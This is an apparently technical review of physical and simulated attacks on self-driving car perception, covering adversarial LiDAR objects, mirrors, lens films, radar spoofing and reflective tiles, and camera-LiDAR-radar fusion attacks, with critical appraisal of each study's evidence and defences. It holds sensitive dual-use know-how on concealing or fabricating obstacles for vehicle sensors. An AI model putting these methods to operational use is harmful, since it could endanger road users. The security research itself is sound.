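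Cheng and colleagues call simulation an effective substitute for physical tests, but their evidence for this is thin. They printed one object, put it on a small car and showed that it affected a detector using a real LiDAR. This confirms that an attack can carry over to a real sensor, but they report no success rate, so it is unclear how often it does. They left physical trials out of their protocol because of the cost and the lack of standard set-ups. Their simulations also set the reflectivity of every point to zero, although real detectors often use reflectivity, which depends on the object's material and differs between LiDAR models.

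### Objects made from text prompts

*Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) searches through descriptions of pedestrians instead of moving the corners of a mesh. The program uses a language model to generate one change to the description at a time, either to the pedestrian's shape, including carried items, or to their appearance, such as clothing. Generative models turn each description into a 3D figure. A simulation then adds the figure to the camera images and LiDAR scan, and the program keeps the change if it lowers the detectors' confidence. The program penalizes figures that no longer resemble real pedestrians. The attack is black-box because it uses only the detectors' final boxes and confidence scores. Each figure takes up to 800 detector runs.

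The test used 10 scenes from nuScenes, with five moments from each. The figure stood 5 to 15 metres ahead and faced one of four directions. The targets were YOLOv10x, which finds objects in single images, and MambaFusion, a 3D detector that combines camera and LiDAR data. The success rate is the share of trials in which a detector missed the figure.

| Figure | Missed by the camera detector (%) | Missed by the fusion detector (%) | Missed by both (%) |
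|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 5.0 | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| Random changes | 14.1 | 35.0 | 13.9 |
| Agent-OBJ | 68.0 | 96.0 | 64.0 |

The figures also worked on detectors that were not used in the search. BEVFusion missed them in 98.7 per cent of trials. On KITTI, which was recorded with different sensors, both detectors missed them in 58.9 per cent. Removing the penalty for unnatural figures raised the original rate for both detectors from 64.0 to 80.4 per cent, so the attack is harder when the figures must look like pedestrians.

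The 96 per cent for the fusion detector probably overstates the danger, because a detection counted only if it had the right class and an IoU of more than 0.5 with the figure. For a person 60 centimetres wide, a box of the right size that is just over 20 centimetres too far to one side counts as a miss. So does a well-placed box labelled "barrier". A planner would avoid the figure in both cases. The strict rule may also explain why the fusion detector missed one in five ordinary figures at such short range.

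Li and colleagues list much lower rates for older attacks, including 20.9 per cent for the object of Cao and colleagues against both detectors. That comparison is doubtful because it gives a lower rate, 18.6 per cent, against the camera detector alone, which is impossible if both rates come from the same trials. The older attacks also assumed different knowledge of the target. Nobody has yet built one of the Agent-OBJ figures, and a real one would have to reproduce the generated shape and colours.

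### Mirrors

A mirror can change the point cloud without exploiting any weakness in the neural network. It reflects a laser beam in a new direction, so the beam never reaches the object behind the mirror. The sensor may get no echo, or it may measure the ground or another surface instead.

A mirror can also add points. Suppose a beam hits a mirror 5 metres away, reflects to a wall 7 metres from the mirror and returns by the same route. The LiDAR calculates positions as if light travelled in a straight line, so it records a point 5 + 7 = 12 metres away, behind the mirror. Enough of these points together can look like a vehicle.

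*Seeing is Deceiving* tested both effects outdoors. In the removal test, a mirror stood between a stationary car and a traffic cone. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at every mirror angle tested, and Autoware's map of the surroundings marked its position as free space. The LiDAR also failed to show the mirror itself as an obstacle.

In the addition test, the reflected points led CenterPoint to detect a nonexistent vehicle with up to 74 per cent confidence. When Autoware drove the car at 8 kilometres per hour, it stopped for this false vehicle. Depending on the mirror's angle, the false vehicle appeared either well before a turn or only a few metres away, which made the car brake abruptly.

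The researchers then added the measured effect to the CARLA driving simulator. A car travelling at over 25 kilometres per hour stopped within about one second, and the car behind ran into it in all three configurations the study lists. The car behind used simple rules for keeping its distance, so the collisions depend partly on how it was programmed.

The stopping test is a closed-loop result, unlike most of the evidence for adversarial objects. But it took place at or slightly above walking pace, in dry weather and with one family of LiDAR. The removal test did not involve a moving car, so it does not show whether the cone would have stayed hidden as the viewing angle changed.

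### Films over the sensors

In 2026 Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich presented an attack that changes the sensor's view instead of the scene by covering cameras and LiDARs with a transparent film that bends light by a fixed angle. They tested it in simulation, in a laboratory and on a research vehicle, according to the abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026).

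A shift of 20 degrees had little effect on detection confidence but changed the objects' positions. An object 20 metres ahead would appear about 7 metres (20 × tan 20°), or roughly two lanes, to one side. The detector reports the object, but a planner would treat the lane it is really in as empty.

The shift also disrupted the camera's lane detection and the LiDAR software that estimates the car's own movement. The researchers warn that these errors could steer a car into the opposite lane, but the abstract contains no report of this happening.

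Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker must touch the sensor. This is much less practical than placing something on the road, although sensors on the outside of a parked car are within reach. The attacker could also just cover the sensor, but a car can recognise a blocked sensor fairly easily, whereas the data still look normal with the film. If the film covers only one sensor, the camera and LiDAR should disagree by far more than the usual calibration drift of up to 2 degrees.

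### Would the car still avoid the object?

The planner may still have evidence of an obstacle when the detector misses it. When an adversarial object on a car's roof hides the car from the detector, the points from both remain in the cloud, whereas laser removal takes the real points away. Software that also marks occupied space, or treats any group of points in the lane as an obstacle, could still stop for the car. Mirrors defeat this fallback because the hidden object returns no points. In the Apollo simulation, a full driving system ran into an object even though its points were present.

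The consequences of missing an object depend on what it is and where it is. A self-driving car does not need to brake for a hidden car parked outside its path. Hitting a light traffic cone does little damage, so the 100 per cent collision rate in the simulation measures how often the car failed to stop, not the resulting harm. A missed cone can still matter if it marks a closed lane. *SoK* likewise concludes that when LiDAR reports an object that does not exist, the traffic situation determines whether the car makes a planning error.

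If a detector misses an object only at a distance, as PointRCNN did, the car may detect it as it gets closer, though perhaps too late to brake gently. If the detector misses the object at most distances, the misses can continue until impact, and a tracker that requires four consecutive detections may discard the occasional correct one.

Radar would probably be most useful against the rooftop attack, because a car's metal body reflects radio waves strongly whatever is on its roof. Plastic reflects them much more weakly, so radar might miss a printed cone, and its response to an Agent-OBJ figure would depend on the figure's material. Cao and colleagues argue that emergency braking based on radar or ultrasound would not reliably prevent a crash. They cite a study in which the systems in popular cars failed to avoid 60 per cent of crashes, and add that a sudden stop can cause a collision from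 behind. Even so, a backup that works in the other 40 per cent of cases would prevent many collisions.

Radar should help against the film because it would still measure the true direction of a car ahead. It is less certain to help against mirrors, because their metal coating can deflect radio waves too, so radar might also miss the hidden object. *Seeing is Deceiving* suggests comparing the LiDAR with cameras or radar to counter mirrors, but did not test this on a car. When the sensors disagree, the software still has to determine which one is wrong. A LiDAR detection with no match in the camera image could be a reflection, but at night it could also be a real person who is too dark to show up in the image.

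## Radar attacks: false, hidden and moved objects

When a camera and a LiDAR give conflicting results, radar could provide the deciding measurement. Its radio waves are about 4 millimetres long, thousands of times longer than light waves, so printed patterns, glare and laser pulses don't affect it. But an attacker can transmit false radio signals or change how an object reflects the radar's own signals.

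### How radar measures range and speed

Most automotive radars transmit a continuous wave whose frequency rises steadily during a short sweep, which engineers call a chirp. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. The radar mixes the echo with the signal it is sending at that moment and measures the difference between the two frequencies, called the beat frequency. The farther away the object is, the larger the difference. The range is

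R = cf/(2S)

where c is the speed of light, f is the beat frequency and S is the sweep rate, the speed at which the transmitted frequency rises. Suppose the frequency rises by 50 megahertz (MHz) every microsecond and the beat frequency is 10 MHz. The echo then took 10/50 = 0.2 microseconds, or 200 nanoseconds, so the object is 30 metres away.

The receiver filters out beat frequencies above a limit, typically 10 to 20 MHz. With a limit of 15 MHz, the radar in the example could detect objects up to 45 metres away, and a slower sweep would extend its range. The filter also removes many unrelated signals, so a false signal gets through reliably only if it sweeps at almost the same rate as the radar and at almost the same time.

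Speed comes from the phase of the echo, its position within the cycle of the wave. A moving object is at a slightly different distance for each sweep, which changes the phase. Its speed towards or away from the radar is

v = φλ/(4πT)

where φ is the phase change between two sweeps, λ is the wavelength and T is the time from one sweep to the next. If T is 20 microseconds, a car approaching at 10 metres per second moves only 0.2 millimetres between sweeps. This shortens the round trip by 0.4 millimetres, about a tenth of a wavelength, so the phase changes by about 37 degrees. A radar typically sends 256 sweeps per frame, enough to measure this change accurately. Several antennas, which receive the echo at slightly different phases, provide its direction.

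The software then looks for strong returns at each combination of range and speed. It sets the threshold for each value from the values around it, because a fixed threshold would produce many false alarms in a cluttered scene. This is also a weakness, because extra clutter around an object raises the threshold that the object's return must exceed.

### MadRadar

Early attacks on automotive radar mostly assumed that the attacker knew the radar's settings. *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) describes a black-box system from Duke University that infers these settings from the radar's signal in real time. The system estimates the sweep rate, the interval between sweeps and the start of the next frame. As in LiDAR spoofing, any timing error shifts the false object, but in simulations, observing six frames was enough to keep the shift below 2 metres in 95 per cent of cases.

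To add a false object, MadRadar sends a copy of the radar's sweeps with a delay that matches the desired distance and a phase change that matches the desired speed. The false object moves consistently from frame to frame, which should help it get past a tracker. To hide a real object, MadRadar adds clutter at the object's distance and speed so the real echo no longer stands out. Doing both at once makes the object appear to move somewhere else.

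The attacker still needs to know the radar's position and speed to add an object, and the target's position and speed to hide one. MadRadar also can't fake a direction, so the attacker must be in the same direction from the radar as the false object.

Hunt and colleagues simulated full-scale automotive radars at 77 gigahertz, with false objects 50 to 100 metres away. The attack succeeded in more than 90 per cent of 500 frames. Nine in ten successful attacks placed the object within about 1.3 metres of the chosen distance. The few failures could produce large errors, which raised the average error for one radar to 4.3 metres.

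Hiding worked much less well at close range. With the attacker 75 metres from the radar, the chance of detecting the target dropped steeply only when the target was about 25 metres away or farther. At shorter distances, the target's echo was stronger than the attacker's signal. A car travelling at about 67 kilometres per hour and braking at 7 metres per second squared can stop within 25 metres, not counting reaction time. At higher speeds, it could not stop in time for a stationary car that reappeared on the radar at that distance.

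The team also built a working prototype, but its equipment could not reach automotive frequencies, so both the attacker and the target radar operated at 1.5 GHz. This radar could separate objects only if they were at least about 6 metres apart. In 100 trials with false objects 60 to 200 metres away, the range error was at most 9.7 metres in 90 per cent of them. Three demonstrations used real vehicles.

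| Demonstration | Radar | Attacker | Real vehicle | Effect on the radar's detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | Stationary | Stationary, 15 m from the radar | Driving away at 32 km/h | The vehicle disappears at about 50 m |
| Move | Stationary | Stationary, 15 m from the radar | Driving away at about 32 km/h | The vehicle seems to approach from 75 m |
| Move while driving | In a car at 16 km/h | In the target vehicle | Driving away at 47 km/h | The vehicle seems to approach from 100 m |

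These case studies show that the method works over the air, but the evidence for accurate attacks at 77 GHz comes from simulation. The studies cover individual cases, so they don't provide a success rate, and no driving software acted on the detections.

Other work partly fills this gap. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports wireless attacks on automotive-grade radars at 76 to 78 GHz, including some that created several moving false objects at chosen angles. The attacks also used noise to hide real objects, which casts doubt on Hunt and colleagues' claim that their attack was the first to do so. A survey, *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), describes mmSpoof, a device that fooled commercial automotive radars at more than 100 metres by altering their signals and reflecting them back.

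Hiding an object this way is closely related to accidental interference, where radars on neighbouring cars share the same frequencies and sometimes mask real objects or create false ones. Standard protection finds and removes short disturbances in the received signal. MadRadar's signal looks like an ordinary echo at that stage, so Hunt and colleagues expect this protection to fail.

### Reflective objects instead of false signals

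Some newer radar detectors pass the processed signal to a neural network, which learns the pattern of strong and weak echoes from different parts of a car. In *TileMask*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023) changed this pattern by attaching small reflective objects to the target car. The angle of a metal surface determines how much of the signal returns to the radar. A computer search that used white-box knowledge of the network found shapes and positions that made the detector miss the car.

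The researchers drove a car with an automotive-band radar towards the target, from 20 metres away to 2 metres, ten times in each of four places. The detector found the target in 95 per cent of 2,243 frames without the objects and 7 per cent of 2,316 frames with them. With the objects present, it never detected the target beyond 8 metres, and detected it in 20 per cent of frames closer than that. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared can stop within 8 metres only if it is travelling below about 38 kilometres per hour.

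The comparison below shows how much depended on the optimised shape.

| Method | Frames in which the detector missed the car (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5 |
| Plain metal boards, placed at random | 7 |
| Plain metal boards, optimised | 30 |
| False signal | 15 |
| TileMask | 93 |

The randomly placed boards had almost no effect. The false signal also did poorly because it did not change the pattern of echoes from the car. However, Zhu and colleagues used an older spoofing method and added its signal to recorded data, so the 15 per cent may not apply to MadRadar. Hunt and colleagues designed MadRadar to attack radars that use thresholds and clustering, and did not test it on a neural network.

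The objects also worked on some targets they were not designed for. The detector missed a different real saloon car in 88 per cent of frames, but a simulated SUV in only 38 per cent. Objects developed for the first neural network succeeded against three others in 50 to 72 per cent of frames. Separately designed objects reduced the detection rate for a pedestrian from 89 to 5 per cent.

These results weaken the argument that radar will detect a car because its metal body reflects strongly. The body still reflects, but a neural network may no longer recognise the pattern as a car. A simpler detector that reports any strong return might still find it. The study did not test such a detector, nor did it connect the neural network to driving software.

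### Radars that vary their sweeps

Most false signals depend on predicting the radar's next sweep, so an obvious defence is to make the sweeps unpredictable. Hunt and colleagues tested this by randomly shifting the start of each frame, usually by no more than 3 microseconds. A shift of one microsecond changes the apparent distance of a false object by 150 metres, so the attack could no longer place objects accurately. But the target still disappeared when the attacker spread the clutter over a much wider span of distances and speeds, though the wider clutter should be easier to notice. Timing randomisation in LiDARs has the same limit.

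Random frequency hopping, another form of this defence, starts each sweep at a different frequency. *BlueFMCW* (2020) proposed it against both interference and spoofing. *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (2026) examines hopping as protection against accidental interference, and its model shows that a sweep using the whole available frequency band leaves no room to hop. Narrower sweeps leave room but give coarser range resolution. The smallest separation a radar can distinguish is c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the width of the sweep, which gives 15 centimetres for a 1 GHz sweep.

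Varying the sweep rate can expose devices that reflect the radar's signal at a shifted frequency. If a device adds 10 MHz, the apparent range increases by 30 metres at a sweep rate of 50 MHz per microsecond and by 37.5 metres at 40 MHz per microsecond. The false object therefore jumps when the rate changes, while a real one stays where it is. Qian and Pathak (2025), in *Toward Spoofing-Resilient and Communication-Integrated MmWave Radar Sensing*, also vary the sweeps so that altered signals produce a different pattern from normal echoes. In field tests with 77 GHz radars, their method reliably detected fake objects in both distance and speed measurements.

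*AttackDeceiver* (2026) detects false targets by comparing the range and speed measured by two interleaved channels. Its prototype recognised more than 97.9 per cent of them. If attackers try to adapt, the waveform causes their false objects to show unrealistic changes in speed. The defence could still be unsafe if it wrongly rejected real objects, since this would cause the missed detections it was meant to prevent. *Mitigating Cybersecurity Attacks on Automotive Radar Systems* (Kahlert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses random sequences to reject deliberate interference, but tests the method only in simulation.

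In 2023, Hunt and colleagues wrote that no commercial automotive radar could randomise its sweeps from frame to frame. Even if newer models can, randomising won't help against TileMask, because its reflective objects return the radar's own signal whatever form it takes.

### Imaging radar and its value as a check

One weakness of conventional automotive radar as a check on other sensors is that it measures direction only coarsely. If a radar can only separate objects that are at least 5 degrees apart, its sideways resolution at 50 metres is about 4.4 metres, which is more than the width of a lane. It can confirm that something is 50 metres ahead, but it can't reliably show which lane the object is in.

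Second, many systems filter out stationary returns because bridges, signs and metal road covers all reflect radio waves, and braking for each would be dangerous. A radar that does not measure height can't easily distinguish a bridge from a stopped car beneath it. A system with such a filter might ignore the parked car in the TileMask test even without an attack. It might also fail to confirm a real stationary obstacle that a camera attack has made to look farther away.

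Imaging radar, also called 4D radar, could reduce both problems. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists its four measurements as range, horizontal direction, vertical direction and speed towards or away from the sensor. The radar still needs good vertical resolution, because a bridge 5 metres above it and 100 metres ahead appears only about 3 degrees above the horizontal. *The Impact of 2D Segmentation Backbones on Point Cloud Predictions* (2025) describes 4D radar point clouds as much noisier and sparser than LiDAR's. According to *Radar2Plan* (2026), earlier studies showed that 4D radar is useful for detection, but not whether it improves the path a car plans.

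Better resolution may also make spoofing harder. In UC San Diego's *team develops new attacker device to improve autonomous car safety*, one of mmSpoof's developers suggests using a radar that receives several reflections from each car to identify the true one. An attacker would then have to imitate a group of points instead of one. This defence is plausible, but LiDAR attacks overcame a similar obstacle within a few years, and the attacks described above were not tested against it.

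### Why researchers have tested radar less

*SoK* covers 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. Seven target radar alone, compared with 17 for cameras and 17 for LiDAR. Four of the seven assume the attacker has full knowledge of the system.

This gap has practical causes. Researchers can test a camera attack by editing images from a public dataset, but Shi and colleagues describe the public datasets that combine radar and camera data as too small and often poorly calibrated. Physical tests of false signals need expensive radio equipment. Hunt and colleagues estimate that hardware for automotive frequencies would cost tens of thousands of dollars, so their prototype used a lower frequency.

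The small number of published attacks is therefore weak evidence that radar is secure. The stronger argument for including radar is that an attacker who wants to deceive all the sensors has to affect the radio signal as well. However, *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports hiding a vehicle from radar, camera and LiDAR with a single type of object.

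## Attacks on detectors that fuse several sensors

Engineers often count sensor fusion as a defence because the LiDAR and radar still deliver correct measurements if an attacker deceives only the camera. Whether the attacker has to fool every sensor at once depends on the attacker's goal and on how the software merges the data.

In late fusion, the number of sensors an attacker would have to fool depends on the rule for merging their results. The table shows this number for a system in which a camera, a LiDAR and a radar each produce their own list of objects.

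| The system reports an object if | Sensors to fool to fabricate an object | Sensors to fool to conceal an object |
|---|---|---|
| any one sensor detects it | 1 | 3 |
| at least two sensors detect it | 2 | 2 |
| all three sensors detect it | 3 | 1 |

No rule requires the attacker to fool all three sensors for both purposes. Feature-level fusion doesn't use such a rule, so only experiments can show how a detector that fuses features reacts when one sensor's data is false.

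### A patch that only the camera can see

In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six fused detectors through the camera and left the LiDAR data untouched. (They are not the Cheng and colleagues who compared rooftop objects.) The white-box attack used printed patches to conceal real objects.

The camera looks like a poor choice of target, because these detectors rely more on LiDAR. Cheng and colleagues use a simplified model of fusion to explain why the attack can work anyway. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that a detector combines a camera feature a and a LiDAR feature b as

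c = 0.2a + 0.8b

With a = 1 and b = 2, the combined feature c is 1.8. If the attacker changes a to −8, c drops to zero, although b is still correct. The low weight protects against small camera errors, but an attacker can search for a pattern that causes an unusually large error.

A patch covers only a small part of the image, so the team first measured which parts are sensitive. Their program blends a pattern p into the image x:

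x′ = (1 − M)x + Mp

The mask M has a value between 0 and 1 at each place in the image. At 0 the original pixel stays, and at 1 the pattern replaces it. The program then adjusts p and M to make this sum as small as possible:

average squared confidence of the detections + λ × average squared value of M

Changing more of the image lowers the confidence but raises the second term, and λ sets the balance between the two. M therefore stays high only where a change lowers the confidence most. These areas can include parts of the image that the detector doesn't use to recognise objects. For example, a pattern on an empty stretch of road may disrupt the detection of a pedestrian even if the road itself contributes nothing to that detection.

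In four of the fused detectors, the sensitive areas were mainly on the objects. In both versions of BEVFusion, they covered the whole scene, including the road. Cheng and colleagues then tested one patch on the road and another on a car ahead. The table also includes BEVFormer, which uses only cameras.

| Detector | mAP (%) without and with road patch | Confidence in the target car without and with patch on it |
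|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (Peking University and Alibaba) | 82.4 → 35.3 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 88.6 → 55.3 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 75.8 → 75.9 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 80.7 → 80.8 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 85.0 → 86.2 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 72.4 → 71.6 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 51.9 → 51.4 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

The patch on the car worked against every detector. On average it reduced the fused detectors' confidence to 0.156, well below the study's cut-off of 0.3, while their detection of other objects hardly changed. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, lost 90 per cent of its confidence, and the fused detectors lost 79 per cent on average, so the untouched LiDAR data helped only a little.

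The road patch affected only the two BEVFusion detectors. It cut the Peking University version's AP for pedestrians from 99.0 to 24.2 per cent. Cheng and colleagues think the image encoder explains the difference. Both BEVFusion detectors use Swin, a transformer that lets distant parts of an image influence each other, so a pattern on the road can change the features of a pedestrian some distance away. TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and BEVFormer use ResNet, which processes an image in small windows, usually 3 by 3 pixels. LiDAR can't explain the difference, because BEVFormer has none and also resisted the patch.

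To check this, the team retrained the MIT version with ResNet, and its sensitive areas became more concentrated on objects. The encoder is a likely cause, but this doesn't establish it, because the team doesn't report a road-patch attack on the retrained detector and the designs also differ in other ways. For example, TransFusion and DeepInteraction begin their search for objects with LiDAR features, while BEVFusion begins with the fused features.

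False images did far more harm here than missing images. In the tests described earlier, the Peking University version lost less than 3 points of mAP when five of its six cameras were removed. The road patch lowered its mAP by 47 points, although on different data. Tests that remove sensors can therefore make a fused detector look safer against an attacker than it is.

The road results come from only one nuScenes scene, in which the car is stopped at a traffic light. The team optimised the patch on the first half of the recording and tested it on the second half, which has the same background. In tests, the patch worked up to about 9 metres from the car and had almost no effect at 10. A car approaching at speed would have detected most pedestrians before getting that close, so the road patch mainly threatens a car that is waiting or moving slowly.

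For the physical test, the team photographed three volunteers with and without a printed patch on the ground. They put the photographs into 30 recorded frames and kept the LiDAR data from the original recording, in which pedestrians stood in similar places. The average confidence fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This shows that the pattern still works after being printed and photographed, but the camera and LiDAR never recorded the attacked scene together, and no driving software acted on the detections. Cheng and colleagues also left out late fusion, which Apollo and Autoware use. They expect the effect there to depend on how much weight the software gives the camera.

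An attacker with access to the training data could also attack through the camera. *BadFusion* describes a backdoor, in which poisoned training images make the detector react to a particular visual trigger. The detector works normally until that trigger appears in the camera image.

### The frustum attack: false points behind a real car

When an attack on a fused detector targets only the LiDAR, the camera still shows the true scene. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, first simulated the simplest such attack, which adds false points without regard to the image. Fusion protected three of the four detectors against this attack, which generally succeeded against them in less than 5 per cent of attempts. The exception was EPNet, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even without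 an attack.

The frustum attack gets around this protection by placing the false points in line with a real car. The car fills a rectangle in the camera image, and lines from the camera through the rectangle's corners enclose a pyramid-shaped region called a frustum. Anything inside the frustum appears within the rectangle, however far away it is, because a pixel gives a direction but no distance.

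Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is 25 metres straight ahead of a camera with a focal length of 1000 pixels. The car appears 1000 × 1.8/25 = 72 pixels wide in the image. A group of false points of the same width, 7 metres behind the car, covers the middle 1000 × 1.8/32 = 56 of those pixels, so the detector matches the false points with the image features of a car. If the same group were 5 metres to one side, it would project about 156 pixels from the centre, where the image might show only empty road.

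In this attack, the camera's box around the real car is correct, but it fits a car at 32 metres almost as well as one at 25. Apparent size is a weak clue to distance. A vehicle that fills 72 pixels would be 1.8 metres wide at 25 metres and 2.3 metres wide at 32, but vehicle widths vary by about half a metre anyway.

Hallyburton and colleagues attacked Frustum PointNet, a detector that uses each camera box to select the LiDAR points it searches for an object. In one example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 points. When only 20 false points were added about 7 metres behind it, the detector put its box around the false points instead. Because it allows one 3D box for each camera box, it no longer detected the car at its true position. The attack both fabricated an object and concealed a real one, in effect moving the car.

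The main test ran more than 75 million simulated attacks on KITTI scenes against four fused detectors and three that use only LiDAR. For each vehicle, the researchers varied the number and distance of the false points, using up to 200. A random group of points worked about as well as points forming the outline of a car. On every detector, nearly every vehicle between 15 and 40 metres away had at least one combination of number and distance that produced a false detection. At 35 metres, a suitable combination could also hide about half of the real vehicles from every detector except EPNet.

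These figures overstate the danger on the road because they count the best of many attempts on each vehicle. An attacker there cannot try hundreds of combinations on the same frame and choose the best. The figures are also not directly comparable with the 5 per cent for the simple attack. But AVOD, one of the fused detectors, also made frequent false detections in separate tests of single combinations, particularly when the real car was farther away, so the weakness doesn't depend entirely on choosing the best attempt.

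The attack is black-box with regard to the detector, since the attacker only has to know roughly where a real car is. However, the attacker must synchronise with the LiDAR to choose the distance of false points. In the physical test, the researchers placed points behind a target car in the data of a VLP-16 and moved them gradually nearer and farther away, while the LiDAR and the attack equipment both stood still. In later measurements on newer sensors with timing randomisation, the distance of false points was off by up to 45 metres. Such points would stay inside the frustum, because their direction does not change, but they might be too scattered to look like a car.

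Hallyburton and colleagues also examined whether tracking would filter out the false detections. They used a tracker that rejects any detection too far from an object's predicted path. In one scene, they simulated ten false detections of an object apparently approaching the car over two seconds. The tracker accepted eight and then predicted a collision in just over a second. In a motorway scene, five altered frames made the car ahead appear to accelerate away, which would lead adaptive cruise control to close the gap.

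Another test used Apollo, which detects objects separately in camera and LiDAR data and then merges the results. The team recorded a drive in a simulator, added false points to the recording and ran Apollo on the altered data. When they replayed Apollo's commands in the simulator, the car braked hard and stopped in its lane. The test was close to closed-loop, except that the sensor data could not change in response to the braking.

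None of these detectors used radar. Radar measures distance directly, so it would still measure the real car at 25 metres, and a system that used that measurement would have evidence against the false position.

### One type of object against camera, LiDAR and radar

*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* shows how small objects can conceal a car from detectors that fuse camera, LiDAR and radar data. A colour pattern on the objects disturbs the camera detector. The objects also add or block laser returns where the LiDAR detector is sensitive to them, and a smooth metal layer deflects radar waves so that less of the car's echo returns. A computer search with white-box access to the detectors finds a suitable combination.

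At two locations, the researchers drove a test car with all three sensors towards a target car, from 30 metres away to 5 metres. The system used late fusion, with YOLOv3 for the images, PointPillars for the LiDAR and a signal threshold for the radar. They counted a frame as a success for the attack only if no sensor detected the target. This is a strict definition of concealment, because a car that no sensor detects stays undetected whichever rule the software uses to merge the detections.

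| Detected by | Without the objects (% of 343 frames) | With the objects (% of 351 frames) |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 97 | 4 |
| Camera | 99 | 7 |
| Radar | 100 | 0 |
| At least one sensor | 100 | 10 |

In tests where drones carried the objects, the attack success rate was 90 per cent. It was similar at speeds from 8 to 32 kilometres per hour and when another car drove past. In another test, the researchers fixed objects to the target car. The LiDAR then detected the car in 6 per cent of frames, the camera in 1 per cent and the radar in none.

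The target stayed completely hidden until the test car was 15 metres away. Between 10 and 5 metres, at least one sensor detected it in 24 per cent of frames. At 32 kilometres per hour, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 6 metres to stop, not counting reaction time, so a late detection could in principle prevent a crash. But a tracker may discard intermittent detections. When the team fed the results into Apollo's planner, the planned drive ended in a simulated collision in both places, while without the objects the car stopped 8 metres short.

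This experiment is the best physical evidence in this section, because a moving car recorded the attack with all its sensors. It also required the most preparation, since the attacker had full knowledge of the detectors and optimised the objects for a chosen place and target. The radar used a simple threshold, so the result does not show how a radar with a neural network would react.

A comparison on 100 KITTI scenes tests the value of a third sensor more directly. The researchers added simulated radar data, since KITTI has none, and tried an earlier rooftop object designed to fool cameras and LiDAR. The camera detected the car in 1 per cent of cases, the LiDAR in 51 per cent and the radar in all of them. The attack never succeeded, because the system needed only one sensor to detect the car. If it had required two sensors to agree, it would have missed the car in nearly half of the cases.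 The team's own objects had a success rate of 94 per cent.

They also tested six detectors that merge the data earlier and use different combinations of sensors. All six detected every target without the attack, but none detected more than 10 per cent of the targets with it. BEVFusion, which uses camera and LiDAR, detected only 8 per cent.

To find out which sensor dominates each system, the team varied one property of the objects at a time and measured how much the final confidence changed. They used position as a proxy for the LiDAR, colour for the camera and orientation for the radar. The table gives each sensor's share of the effect.

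| System | Type of fusion | LiDAR | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBFusion | Late | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| BEVFusion | Feature-level | 0.81 | 0.19 | not used |
| RadarNet | Feature-level | 0.90 | not used | 0.10 |
| CRFNet | Feature-level | not used | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| LFusion | Feature-level | not used | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| RRPN | One sensor guides the other | not used | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| HD-FPNet | One sensor guides the others | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

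Only WBFusion, which merges finished boxes, gives the three sensors similar influence. In most of the others, one sensor accounts for more than 70 per cent of the effect, so an attacker might need to fool only that sensor. BEVFusion's high LiDAR share is consistent with its collapse when the LiDAR fails.

The exact shares are less reliable than the general pattern. In the team's own measurements, position strongly affected all three kinds of detector, so part of the effect attributed to LiDAR may come from another sensor. An attack on a sensor with a small share can still do serious damage. The camera accounts for only 0.19 in BEVFusion, yet a camera patch removed a large part of the detector's accuracy in tests by Cheng and colleagues.

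### Cross-Modal Phantom: making the sensors agree

While the three-sensor attack conceals a car, *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) considers fabricating an object that appears in the same place in both the camera image and the LiDAR data. If fusion works by checking one sensor against the other, it should accept such an object.

In one hypothetical attack, the attacker projects infrared light that the camera records and sends a false signal to the LiDAR at the same time. Both false measurements have to fall within one fusion cycle, which is about a tenth of a second for the LiDAR that recorded the KITTI dataset. They also have to match in position, so the attacker needs an estimate of the car's sensor calibration. As the car moves, the attacker has to keep updating both the light and the LiDAR signal.

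Khan and Hasan ran the experiment by editing 400 KITTI recordings, without testing any of this equipment or sending a physical signal. They inserted into each recording the image of a car or pedestrian from another scene and a matching group of LiDAR points, 20 to 40 metres ahead. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported an object of the right class at the intended place with a confidence above 0.5.

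| Inserted object | Attempts | False detections | Success rate (%) | Mean confidence of false detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 200 | 176 | 88.0 | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 200 | 166 | 83.0 | 0.56 |
| Both | 400 | 342 | 85.5 | 0.66 |

Only detections with confidence above 0.5 counted, so the mean confidence had to be above 0.5 too. The mean for pedestrians, 0.56, is close to that minimum, although Khan and Hasan call these scores alarmingly high.

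The larger problem is that the result does not show whether fusion played any part. The final network was PointPillars, which in its standard form uses only LiDAR points. Khan and Hasan describe a system that first attaches image features to the points, but do not name the image network that supplied those features. They also report no control experiments using only one half of the attack.

Two such controls would have been simple to run on the same 400 scenes. The first would add the false points but leave the camera image unchanged. If the success rate stayed near 85 per cent, that would suggest the altered image contributed almost nothing to the original attack. If it fell to 20 per cent, agreement between the sensors would explain most of the result. The second would alter the image without adding the points, to test whether camera evidence alone can produce a 3D box.

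The points were quite possibly enough, since false points alone often fooled LiDAR-only detectors in the nine-sensor study and ATLAS.

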